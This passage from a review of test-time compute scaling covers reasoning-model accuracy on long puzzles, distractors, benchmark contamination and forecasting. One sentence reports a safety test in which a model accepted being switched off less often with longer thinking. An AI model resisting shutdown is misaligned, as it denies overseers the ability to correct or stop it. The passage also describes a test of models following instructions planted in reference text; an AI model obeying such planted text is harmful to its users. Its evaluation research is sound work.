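Here ν is the number of items over which accuracy falls about 63% of the way to its floor. On addition, ν was 26.4 for the smallest model and 363.5 for the largest. If the floor is close to zero and each number takes one step to add, the smallest model made a fatal mistake on about 3.7% of steps and the largest on about 0.3%. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6, so larger models handled longer problems, but ν grew more slowly than model size.

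If a model were equally reliable at every step, its accuracy would fall exponentially with the number of steps, but other causes can contribute to such a fall. The researchers stopped each chain at 75,000 tokens and counted unfinished answers as wrong, so some failures may resemble the PITA proofs that never ended. On the bracket problems, the smaller models' accuracy approached zero because they often gave no answer, while the larger models' accuracy levelled off near the 50% expected from guessing.

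Among correct answers, output length grew as a power of the problem size. For finding a number in a list, the exponent was between 0.52 and 0.57, so doubling the list made the output 43% to 48% longer. Larger models did not systematically use fewer tokens.

The growing chains here are consistent with the shrinking ones in *The Illusion of Thinking*, because Laber and colleagues measured length only for correct answers, whereas Shojaee and colleagues included failed attempts. A model that stopped early on most large problems would have short chains on average, even if the chains for its few correct answers were long.

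These four tasks use very common operations. They test whether a model can repeat a familiar operation many times, so they provide little evidence about how it handles new families of problems. Laber and colleagues suggest that the largest tasks may also require longer chains than any in the training data.

### Newer models

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested more recent models on the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. They put the full solution strategy in the prompt and, in one version, asked for only one move per call. In that version, OpenAI's o4-mini made mistakes on at most 8% of attempts at any Tower of Hanoi step, with up to 12 disks. That error rate is too high to complete the 4,095 moves that 12 disks require, but repeating each step and taking a vote can remove most of the mistakes.

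The constant-reliability formula doesn't work for Checkers Jumping, however, because some steps were much harder than others. Most were nearly free of errors, but o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time with 12 or more checkers of each colour, and GPT-5.2 at low effort did so with 15. If a model gets one necessary step right only 40% of the time, it can't solve more than 40% of the puzzles, even if it makes no other errors. Voting lowers accuracy on such a step further, since the wrong move usually gets the most votes.

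The hard steps differed between models, so the puzzle alone doesn't determine which steps are hard. The researchers also got past many of them by having the model predict eight moves ahead and combining predictions from neighbouring positions. On puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, which take 195 moves, o4-mini's success rate rose from 0% with ordinary voting to 76%. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 of each colour, which take 323 moves. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, reasoning models had collapsed at four of each colour, or 24 moves. The improvement reflects the new procedure as well as newer models.

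*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of test to nine puzzle families, with models that include GPT-5 Pro and the thinking version of Kimi K2. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) uses logical deductions of increasing depth. Accuracy fell as the deductions became deeper, but models differed in how much they wrote:

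- Qwen3.6-27B wrote most at depths of 8 to 10, then settled at about 40,000 tokens, roughly half its budget.
- Kimi-K2.6 wrote most at a depth of around 16, then wrote less.
- Qwen3.5 continued to write more at every depth, without necessarily making better deductions.
- GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth, with only modest increases.

Some 2026 models therefore still write less when problems become very hard, but not all reasoning models do. All the models in these tests are older than GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, which got nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, so the best current models may fail only at much larger puzzle sizes.

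### Simple questions with misleading details

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they think longer. In their counting task, a model is told, for example, that it has an apple and an orange, given up to five irrelevant probability statements or pieces of Python code, and then asked how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Other tasks included predicting students' grades from data about their lives and solving zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who has which property.

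The researchers varied thinking length in two ways, which they call controlled and natural overthinking. For controlled overthinking, the prompt gave a token budget and told the model to use all of it, except that OpenAI's models used their built-in effort settings instead. For natural overthinking, the prompt did not mention a budget, and the researchers compared the shortest and longest of five answers to each question. The table shows some of the results as thinking became longer.

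| Task and model | Controlled | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with probability statements, Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Similar fall |
| Counting with probability statements, DeepSeek R1 | No clear trend | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Counting with probability statements, o3 | Stable | Slight fall |
| Counting with code, Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Smaller fall |
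| Counting with code, o3 | Rose | Mixed |
| Zebra puzzles, Claude Opus 4 | Rose, fell, then recovered | Fell |

The natural results are weaker evidence that long thinking causes mistakes. A LessWrong post, *inverse scaling in test time compute*, objects that a confused model may both write more and get the answer wrong. Comparing answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but not for confusion in a particular attempt. R1's 40-point fall, the largest in the table, appeared only in this comparison.

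On the zebra puzzles, all nine models were less accurate in their longer answers when no budget was set. With controlled budgets, four improved overall and most of the others showed no clear trend. Gema and colleagues suggest that a stated budget may discourage unfocused exploration, though confusion would also explain the pattern.

The controlled results are better evidence because the researchers chose the budget. The instruction to use every token could itself have pushed the models towards irrelevant details. However, Claude models also did worse on the counting task with larger budgets when told they did not need to use every token.

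### How the models went wrong

Gema and colleagues name five patterns of failure. In one, Claude models became distracted by irrelevant information. When reasoning about the counting task, they often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors.

OpenAI's models resisted distractors better but tended to apply familiar solutions when a question resembled a problem they recognised. One question describes a room where there is a 50.7% chance that two people share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often tried to solve the birthday problem. o3 became more accurate when extra distractors made the famous problem harder to recognise.

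In the grades task, Claude Opus 4 initially relied mostly on hours of study, the best predictor. With longer thinking, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Adding 8 or 16 examples of students with their grades mostly fixed this, because the model could compare each new student with similar ones. In long answers to the zebra puzzles, the models often tested too many possibilities and treated correct deductions as uncertain.

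In a safety test of whether models accept being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4's acceptance rate fell from 60% to 47% with more thinking, o3's rose from 72% to 76%, and R1's barely changed. Most of the other safety tests showed little or no trend.

The researchers designed the tasks to produce these failures, so the results show that longer thinking can do harm, but not how often. Accuracy stayed high on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, including one that adds irrelevant information. The counting questions were also not unfamiliar in the usual sense, because counting two fruits is easy and the difficulty came from surrounding material that resembled harder problems the models had probably seen in training. The birthday question is the clearest example of a model failing because a problem looked too familiar.

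### Distractors in 2026 studies

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) used existing benchmarks to repeat the comparison of five answers ranked by length. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on BBQ and BBEH-Mini but more accurate on Musique and TauBench-Retail. Once distractors were added, longer answers were less accurate for every model and benchmark tested. This extends the earlier result to more realistic tasks, but confusion could again have caused both the longer answers and the mistakes.

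*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) avoids that problem by switching thinking on or off. Its test puts distracting instructions inside reference text, and the model has to treat them as text rather than follow them. Thinking made Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this. It helped only larger mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their network for each token. The harm from distractors may therefore shrink in more capable models, although this test doesn't show what happens as the thinking budget grows.

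## How failures of transfer are detected

A flat or falling test-time scaling curve is evidence of failed transfer only if the problems were unfamiliar to the model and the extra thinking caused the curve's shape. Both are hard to establish for a released model, because companies rarely publish their training data, and hard problems or a tight token limit can produce the same shape.

### Unknown training data

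*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with its tests. The EU's AI Act now requires a public summary of training data, but in March 2026 Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could not find one from OpenAI, Google or xAI (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026). The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule that August and soon sent its first requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Even with a complete summary, a tester probably could not determine whether a company had used reinforcement learning on, say, scheduling puzzles.

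Testers therefore look for problems that could not have been in the training data. One way is to generate new ones with a program, as OMEGA does. This rules out memorised answers, but the same programs are also convenient for producing training material. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents the puzzle generators used in the budget internalization study as a tool for both testing and reinforcement learning. *RLVE* (2025) gives each of its training tasks a difficulty setting, which can, for example, lengthen the lists in a sorting task. A model may have trained on the whole family of problems, including long versions, without seeing the particular one in the test.

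Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, use the term "distributional contamination" for new test items built on old templates. Keeping a test private doesn't prevent it. They recommend choosing a set of changes, such as new names, new numbers and irrelevant clauses, before scoring, and reporting accuracy on both the original and the altered problems. A clear drop suggests that the model relied on the template. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence about whether the problem type was new to the model, because a model that had practised that type thoroughly would also cope with the changes.

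Another way to detect failures of transfer is to test models on problems written after their release. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics competitions within hours or days of each event. It also compares results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human contestants' scores to allow for differences in difficulty. Many models did 10% to 20% better on the 2024 exam than this comparison predicted, which suggests that its problems had leaked into their training data. Eight of the 30 problems on the 2025 exam, mostly easy ones, had also appeared online earlier in a similar form. Even when a problem is new, its type may not be, and competition mathematics is one of the types most familiar to reasoning models.

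*InteractBench* (2026) averages a model's scores on programming problems released after a cut-off year, then moves the cut-off forward. A sudden drop would suggest that the model had memorised problems from a particular period. None of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, showed such a drop, but the test would not detect training on types of problem that recur every year.

When a model's training data is published, researchers can check directly whether it contains problems like those in a test. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates, which are examples that differ from a test problem in wording but teach the model how to solve it. They found duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and all of those in MBPP, two programming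 benchmarks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. The reinforcement-learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since fixed this error.

Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned models on data with a realistic share of duplicates, about 4 examples in 10,000. On MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points even on problems that had no duplicate in the data. In their wider experiments, such gains mostly did not extend to related benchmarks. A benchmark can therefore become familiar even if many of its problems never leaked. The search for duplicates probably missed some, since it covered all of Olmo's post-training data but only 1% of its pretraining text. It also can't show what stronger, closed models were trained on.

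Contamination can distort the slope of a scaling curve as well as its level. A model that has memorized an answer needs little thinking to give it, so leaked problems probably raise scores most at small budgets and flatten the curve. An agent with access to the web or to files in its test environment may also find the answer during the test, which Angulo and colleagues call acquired contamination. A larger budget gives it more chances to do so, which can make the curve steeper without any improvement in reasoning.

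### Hard problems draw longer chains

In the experiment with divisors and polynomials, long chains may have looked harmful only because models write more on harder problems. Suppose half the problems in a test are easy, and a model solves 85% of them with a short chain and 95% with a long one. The other half are hard, and it solves 20% of them with a short chain and 30% with a long one. If the model writes long chains for 10% of the easy problems and 90% of the hard ones, its short chains are right 78.5% of the time and its long chains only 36.5%. Long chains then look much worse, although they raise accuracy by 10 percentage points on both kinds of problem.

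In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. They had QwQ, LIMO and several versions of R1, all open reasoning models, answer each mathematics and science question five times. They then ranked the five answers by length and calculated accuracy at each rank. The longest answers were about twice as long as the shortest but not consistently more accurate, and on harder sets such as the AIME they were sometimes less accurate. When a model got a question right in some attempts and wrong in others, the correct answers were shorter on average.

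This comparison holds difficulty fixed, but it can't prove that length caused the errors. As in the tests with misleading details, whatever leads a model to a wrong answer may also make it write more.

### Unfinished answers

Unfinished answers normally score zero, so a token limit can also lower accuracy. Zeng and colleagues tested this on the AIME and found that limits below 16,000 tokens lowered accuracy considerably, while higher limits made less difference. They therefore used a limit of 32,000 tokens in their other experiments.

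Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, offers a more precise way to separate unfinished answers from wrong ones. The method compares a model trained with reinforcement learning with its base, the reasoning model from which that training started. At a given budget, let f be the share of answers a model finishes and r the share of finished answers that are right. Accuracy is then f × r, and the change in accuracy has two parts:

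finishing = (f_trained − f_base) × r_trained

reliability = f_base × (r_trained − r_base)

Suppose the base model finishes 50% of its answers and gets 80% of those right, while the trained model finishes 90% and gets 75% right. Accuracy rises from 40% to 67.5%, a gain of 27.5 points. The whole gain comes from answering in time, because finishing more answers adds 30 points (0.4 × 0.75), while lower reliability on finished answers subtracts 2.5 points (0.5 × 0.05).

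The split depends slightly on the order of the calculation. If we multiply the change in finishing by the base's reliability instead, finishing contributes 32 points and reliability minus 4.5. The negative figure doesn't prove that the trained model reasons worse, because the additional problems it finishes may be harder. The trained model could still be right 80% of the time on the half that the base finished and about 69% of the time on the others it finishes, which gives 75% overall. Yang therefore also calculates matched reliability, using only problems that both models finish.

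### Problems the base could not solve

The third part, reach, measures whether the trained model solves problems that were beyond its base. Yang takes eight answers per problem from each model. A problem counts as unsolved for a model only if it finishes all eight answers and gets every one wrong. If U is the set of problems the base leaves unsolved, U′ the set the trained model leaves unsolved, and n the total number of problems, then

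reach = (1/n) × (sum over U of the trained model's pass@1 − sum over U′ of the base's pass@1)

The subtraction allows for luck, since eight attempts can easily miss a problem that a model solves occasionally. Suppose a test has 100 problems. The base leaves 10 unsolved, and the trained model gets 10 of its 80 answers to those right, so the first sum is 10/8, or 1.25. The trained model leaves 8 unsolved, and the base gets 8 of its 64 answers to those right, so the second sum is 8/8, or 1. Reach is (1.25 − 1)/100, or 0.25 percentage points. To make the three parts add up to the change in accuracy, Yang calculates finishing and reliability only on problems outside U and adds the second sum back to reliability.

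### Mathematics training tested on physics

Yang applied the split to 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained on competition mathematics, and tested them on both mathematics and physics. Among the models whose developers described the mix of reinforcement-learning data, nearly all had at most about 1% physics.

With budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the base models finished only 12% to 65% of their physics answers. Whether the models finished their answers accounted for 71% of the change in physics scores, counting gains and losses alike, and for 82% when Yang included MATH-500. A larger token budget could produce much of this gain without training. On problems where the trained models had finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens, the base models' score rose from 44% to 80% when they had 64,000 tokens, compared with the trained models' 68% at 4,000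 tokens.

The pattern changed when each model's budget was set to its own training cap. For 16 of the 20 models, the base already finished at least 93% of its answers at that budget. Reliability on physics rose in all 16, by an average of 3.2 points, while finishing added 0.2. In the other four, finishing added 7.8 points and reliability added 0.2 (2.1 by the matched measure). Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics sets, and at most 1.8 on physics.

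The gain in reliability is evidence that some skill transferred from mathematics to physics, though part of the gain came from the form of the answers. Yang examined 40 problems where the trained model was right more often, and in 12 of them the right and wrong answers differed only in form or grading. The figures for reach are small partly because the definition is strict. If the base model never solves a problem but runs out of tokens on even one attempt, any gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability, not reach. Such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain when the base model's token limit was adequate and about a third when it was too low.

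A tight token limit can make transfer appear to have failed. QuestA and two Polaris models, which trained with long caps, scored below their base models on physics at 16,000 tokens. The deficit disappeared at their training caps, so testing only at 16,000 tokens could have led to the wrong conclusion that mathematics training had damaged their physics performance. Yang recommends comparing a model with its base at or above the training cap and reporting the finishing rate alongside accuracy.

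### Changing how long a model thinks

Raising the token limit is the easiest way to produce a scaling curve, but it may not change how the model reasons. If the model isn't told the limit, answers that already fit stay the same, and accuracy improves only through answers that the old limit cut off. Suppose 60% of answers finish within 8,000 tokens and 90% within 32,000. If a third of the newly finished answers are right, accuracy rises by 10 points. Apart from sampling noise, such a curve can't fall, and it becomes flat once every answer finishes.

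*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on long solutions from reasoning models became more accurate as the limit on response length rose, largely because low limits had cut their responses short. Adding "Wait" to make the models continue gave inconsistent results, as they could switch back and forth between answers.

Zeng and colleagues used the same kind of forced continuation on the AIME, repeating it 40 times. Accuracy fell steadily for QwQ and the smallest R1 model. For LIMO and two larger R1 models, it rose at first and then fluctuated. All the models changed wrong answers to right ones in fewer than 10% of cases. The two larger R1 models usually kept their wrong answers. QwQ and the smallest R1 model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones.

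Forcing a model to revise its answers can raise accuracy on one set of problems and lower it on another. Suppose each revision corrects 5% of the model's wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. If the model starts at 20% accuracy, the first revision adds 4 percentage points and takes away 2. If it starts at 50%, the first revision adds 2.5 points and takes away 5. If the rates stay constant, accuracy moves towards 33% in both cases. A tester could easily mistake these opposite changes for a difference in how well thinking transfers, although only the starting accuracy differs.

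Varying the effort setting is closer to how people use a released model, but the setting controls length only loosely, so a test should record how many tokens the model writes. Tests that use forced continuation should record this too, since it added only about 2,600 tokens in the budget internalization study.

### Finding an answer and choosing it

Comparing pass@1 with pass@k helps explain a low score. A model with a pass@1 of 20% might solve a fifth of the problems every time and the rest never, in which case pass@8 is also 20%. Or it might solve every problem one time in five, in which case pass@8 is 83%. The first model lacks knowledge or skills, while the second can find the answers but needs a better way to recognise them.

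Comparing pass@1 with pass@8 is more informative at several thinking budgets. If pass@8 rises with the budget while pass@1 stays flat, longer chains let the model solve more problems some of the time, but not reliably. If both stay flat, longer chains aren't helping it solve more problems even occasionally. The answers have to be hard to guess, because random guessing can produce a high pass@8 on multiple-choice questions.

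Testers can compare how often the right answer appears anywhere in a single chain with how often it is the final answer. Zeng and colleagues did this for forced revisions, counting a problem as covered if any version of the answer was right. For the same number of tokens, separate attempts covered many more problems than repeated revision of one attempt.

Voting accuracy measures how often the right answer is also the most common one. When Zeng and colleagues raised the number of votes from 2 to 16, the 32-billion-parameter R1 model gained 13 points on the AIME but only 2 on the science test GPQA Diamond. A vote between two answers is no better than a single answer, so these are close to the full gains from voting. The smaller gain on science means that extra samples rarely changed the most common answer from wrong to right. It doesn't show whether the model ever found the right answer, which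 pass@16 on open-ended questions would help to settle.

### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of the right answer in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied hidden states from a chain of thought into a second run of the same model, which had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled a state as recovering if the second run gave the right answer and as failed if it didn't. Even a chain that ended in a wrong answer could contain recovering states.

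They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell recovering states from failed ones on 25 tasks, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives each probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Where the probe was tested | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same task | 0.84 | 0.80 |
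| Another task of the same type | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| A task of a different type | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Some of the signal carried over between tasks, but much less between types of task. Probes trained on arithmetic transferred worst, and for Llama they scored only 0.55 to 0.60 on other types. A probe trained on mathematics would therefore be a poor detector of failed reasoning in an unfamiliar subject. Retraining it on that subject requires questions with known answers, which a tester can use to measure accuracy directly.

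Probes may still help explain a failure. If accuracy is flat but recovering states become more common as the chain grows, the model may be computing something useful that it doesn't put into its answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas did not test this, and neither of their models is a reasoning model. They used the states to steer each direct answer, which raised Llama's average accuracy from 46% to 85%. However, they needed the right answers to choose the states, so the model could not reach 85% this way on new questions.

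### A protocol for testing transfer

A test of transfer should vary the type of problem and the amount of thinking. It needs one type that was probably common in training, such as competition mathematics, and several that probably were not, including some with newly invented rules. The tester should run the same problems of each type at budgets that double from, say, 2,000 to 64,000 tokens, and at the training cap if the developer has published it. A separate run at each effort setting would show whether the result depends on how the tester controls thinking.

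Everything else should stay the same: the model version, prompt, harness, sampling settings, grader and access to tools. Hariri and colleagues argue that a score reflects this whole system, not just the model. Documentation often lacks the detail needed to check this consistency. Angulo and colleagues found that only 13% of the release documents and evaluation papers they audited reported the budget.

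The problem families should also start at similar accuracy, perhaps 30% to 50% at the smallest budget, so that each has room to rise or fall. The tester should choose problems using one set of the model's answers and measure accuracy using another, as Yang did. Otherwise, accuracy will seem to improve on problems where the model was unlucky the first time.

At each compute budget, the tester should force an answer from any unfinished reasoning chain and record accuracy with and without the forced answers. Other useful measurements are the share of chains that finish, the number of tokens written, pass@8 and the share of questions the model declines.

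Before running the test, the tester should also decide how small a gain would count as failure. One reasonable threshold is a quarter of the gain on the familiar family. If that family gains 20 points with forced answers, the threshold is 5 points, and transfer has failed when the 95% confidence interval for the new family's gain lies entirely below it. An interval between 5 and 20 points would indicate partial transfer, and one that crosses 5 points would be inconclusive.

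Small tests can rarely meet this standard. Suppose longer thinking corrects 8% of the answers on the new family and spoils another 8%, so accuracy doesn't change. With 400 problems, each answered once at each budget, the margin of error is about 4 points, and the result counts as failed transfer. With 30 problems, as in one year's AIME, the margin is about 14 points, so the same result is inconclusive.

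The other measurements help to find the cause of a flat or falling curve:

| Result on the new family as the budget grows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is flat only with forced answers | The extra tokens let the model finish, but its forced answers were already as good |
| Accuracy and pass@8 are both flat | The model lacks knowledge or a skill that longer thinking can't supply |
| Accuracy is flat but pass@8 rises | The model finds more right answers but doesn't settle on them reliably |
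| Accuracy falls, though right answers appear earlier in the chains | The model abandons right answers |
| Accuracy is flat and the model writes few extra tokens | The model stops early, so the test has not shown what longer thinking would do |

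## What this means for extrapolating scaling curves

Large token budgets are expensive to test, so a forecast may extend a curve measured at a few smaller budgets. It may also apply a curve from one problem family to another, which requires a separate assumption. Extending a log-linear curve assumes that its slope, the number of points gained from each doubling of the budget, stays the same beyond the tested range. This holds only if the model keeps using the extra tokens and those tokens keep turning wrong or unfinished answers into right ones. Applying the curve to another family assumes that the slope is the same for both. A single test at a small budget would measure accuracy on the new family, but measuring the slope takes at least two budgets. Using mathematics scores at 16,000 tokens to predict a model's legal reasoning at a million tokens requires both assumptions.

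### A worked example

The AIME results of Zavidnyi and colleagues show how badly a forecast can go wrong even within one family. Their Qwen3.5-4B model, trained with a cap of 8,000 tokens, scored 1.1% at 2,000 tokens, 22.7% at 4,000 and 50.4% at 8,000. A straight line fitted to these scores against the logarithm of the budget rises about 25 points per doubling. It predicts 74% at 16,000 tokens, 99% at 32,000 and an impossible 123% at 64,000. The model actually scored 56.5% at both 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

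The table adds two forecasts for the model before this training. The actual scores have margins of error of 8.5 to 10 points.

| Model | Budgets used to fit the line | Budget forecast | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 2,000 to 8,000 | 16,000 | 74% | 56.5% |
| Trained | 2,000 to 8,000 | 32,000 | 99% | 56.5% |
| Untrained | 2,000 to 8,000 | 64,000 | 22% | 78.8% |
| Untrained | 8,000 to 32,000 | 64,000 | 92% | 78.8% |

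The line fitted to the same three small budgets was 42 points too high for the trained model at 32,000 tokens and 57 points too low for the untrained model at 64,000. Anyone who used it to choose a model for large budgets would have chosen the wrong one.

The forecast for the trained model failed because of budget internalization, in which a model learns during training to stop near its cap. The untrained model had not learned to do this. Its curve flattened because fewer attempts were left to finish and those that finished late were less often right. It finished about 5% of its AIME attempts at 8,000 tokens, 33% at 16,000, 67% at 32,000 and 93% at 64,000. Between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, accuracy rose by 31 points, almost as much as the finishing rate. Between 32,000 and 64,000, another 27% of attempts finished but accuracy rose by only 13 points, so roughly half of the newly finished answers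 were right, probably because the longest attempts were on the hardest problems. With only 7% of attempts unfinished at 64,000 tokens, a higher limit could add at most about 7 points.

Choosing a curve that can't exceed 100% doesn't solve the problem. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted to the trained model's three scores predicts 93% at 16,000 tokens, which is further from the actual score than the straight line's prediction. For the untrained model, a logistic curve fitted from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens predicts 90% at 64,000, which is only slightly closer than the line's prediction.

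### The case for projecting upwards

Evaluators have practical reasons to extrapolate anyway. Compute costs are rising, and some safety testers say they get far less time with new models before release, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's o1, argues in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety. He proposes evaluating models with curves of performance against compute. He also wants companies to update their preparedness frameworks, the policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards, to account for realistic high-compute use. If a performance curve is regular at the budgets evaluators can afford, they could project it to larger ones.

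In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt at hacking tasks. The resulting curves were fairly regular, with each doubling of the budget raising the success rate by roughly the same number of points. For about 8% of the tasks, the agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average attempt at the highest budget cost about $10, and none cost more than $60, but a reliable test needs many tasks and several attempts at each. AISI suggests extrapolating from shorter, cheaper runs as one way to estimate performance on long ones.

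A larger token budget also changes estimates of how long a task an agent can handle. In later work, UK AISI estimated each model's 80% time horizon, the human working time of tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to 14, and made the trend across the past year's models about 60% steeper. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, according to AISI.

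Success rates on some tasks stay at zero when token budgets are small. No model the Institute tested completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million and counted only completed attacks would have recorded only zeros, with no trend to extrapolate. The Institute also records how many of the attack's 32 steps an agent completes, so forecasters have some data before the first full success.

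The Institute cautions that these results come from hacking tasks, that METR's results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software engineering, and that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely. It still lists predicting high-budget performance from runs with smaller budgets as an open question.

### Slopes from one benchmark to another

A fuller study from the Institute shows why a slope from one family poorly predicts the slope for another. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks at budgets well above the usual ones. The agents could submit many answers to each task, and software summarised their earlier work when it became too long. The table gives the average gain when the budget rises from the top of the usual range to the largest tested.

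| Benchmark | Increase in tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

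On FrontierMath, a tenfold increase in budget added 11.7 points. The HealthBench budget rose 625-fold, or nearly three tenfold steps, so extrapolating from the FrontierMath slope would give a gain of about 33 points. The actual gain was 0.3 points. The FrontierMath slope is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models, but even a slope one tenth as steep would give about ten times the actual gain. McFadyen and colleagues caution that the flat HealthBench result may reflect the grader or the harness as well as the models' knowledge.

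On the two software benchmarks, the gain from extra tokens also depended on how far along the curve the model already was. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. Most of that improvement came within the range that testers already use, with little above it.

It is also hard to tell whether a curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if the last doubling of the budget implies a gain of less than 1 point per tenfold increase, which is less than 0.3 points for the doubling itself. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, one extra success adds 0.2 points and two add 0.4, so a single success can decide whether a curve counts as flat. With 12 FrontierMath problems, one extra success in the last doubling adds 1.7 points, enough for the curve to count as still rising.

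The scoring rule also affects the curve's shape. On the benchmarks with right and wrong answers, the researchers counted an attempt as successful from the first correct submission onwards, whatever the model submitted later, so the curve can't fall. When they scored only the first or last submission, results were lower on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

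On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it wasn't. A forecast based on the larger gain would be too optimistic for a user who can't check the answers. That forecast may suit a hacking test, since an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked.

### Forecasting repeated attempts

Forecasting is easier when the extra compute is used for separate attempts, because the mathematics of pass@k is known. A common method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, then extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this often fails. The estimates at different values of k come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and a power law may appear only when k is large.

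For example, suppose the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 0.5/k + 0.05/k^0.1. It falls from 55% after one attempt to 9% after ten. If every further tenfold increase in attempts reduced it by the same factor, only 0.2% would remain after a thousand attempts, but the formula gives 2.6%. The early decline comes mostly from solving the easy problems, so it provides little information about how quickly more attempts will solve the hard ones.

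Kazdan and colleagues estimate how difficulty varies across problems. They assume the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each problem. They also spend more of the sampling budget on problems that look hard. Their forecasts matched the results of tests with 10,000 attempts per problem more closely than forecasts from earlier methods did.

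The method assumes that every attempt at a problem is independent and has the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues therefore exclude systems that revise their work or learn from feedback. A long chain of thought also breaks the assumption, because each step depends on the steps before it. So an accurate forecast of pass@1,000 is not evidence that a forecast for a chain a thousand times as long will be accurate.

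*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) describes the exact limit on what we can learn from even independent attempts. One attempt per problem can't distinguish a model with a 50% chance of solving each problem from one that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Testing a million more problems once each would not distinguish them either, but a second attempt at each problem would help.

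Singh and Singh prove that n attempts per problem determine pass@k only up to k = n. Beyond that, a range of values usually fits the same results, and adding problems with the same number of attempts can't eliminate this range. They calculated these ranges from public data in which models made 10,000 attempts at each problem. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark, results from 16 attempts per problem fit any pass@1,000 between 83% and 99.9%. With 64 attempts, the range narrowed to 93.2% to 93.4%, which contains the 93.3% calculated from the full data. These ranges leave out sampling error, so the ranges in a real test would be wider.

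Fitted forecasts can still be used, but they depend on the assumed distribution where the data don't settle the answer. On GSM8K, a beta distribution fitted to data from 64 attempts predicted that about 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, whereas the best estimate from the full data was 0.2%. The difference hardly changes the accuracy, but the forecast underestimated the share of unsolved problems by a factor of about 200.

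### Larger tasks and longer thinking

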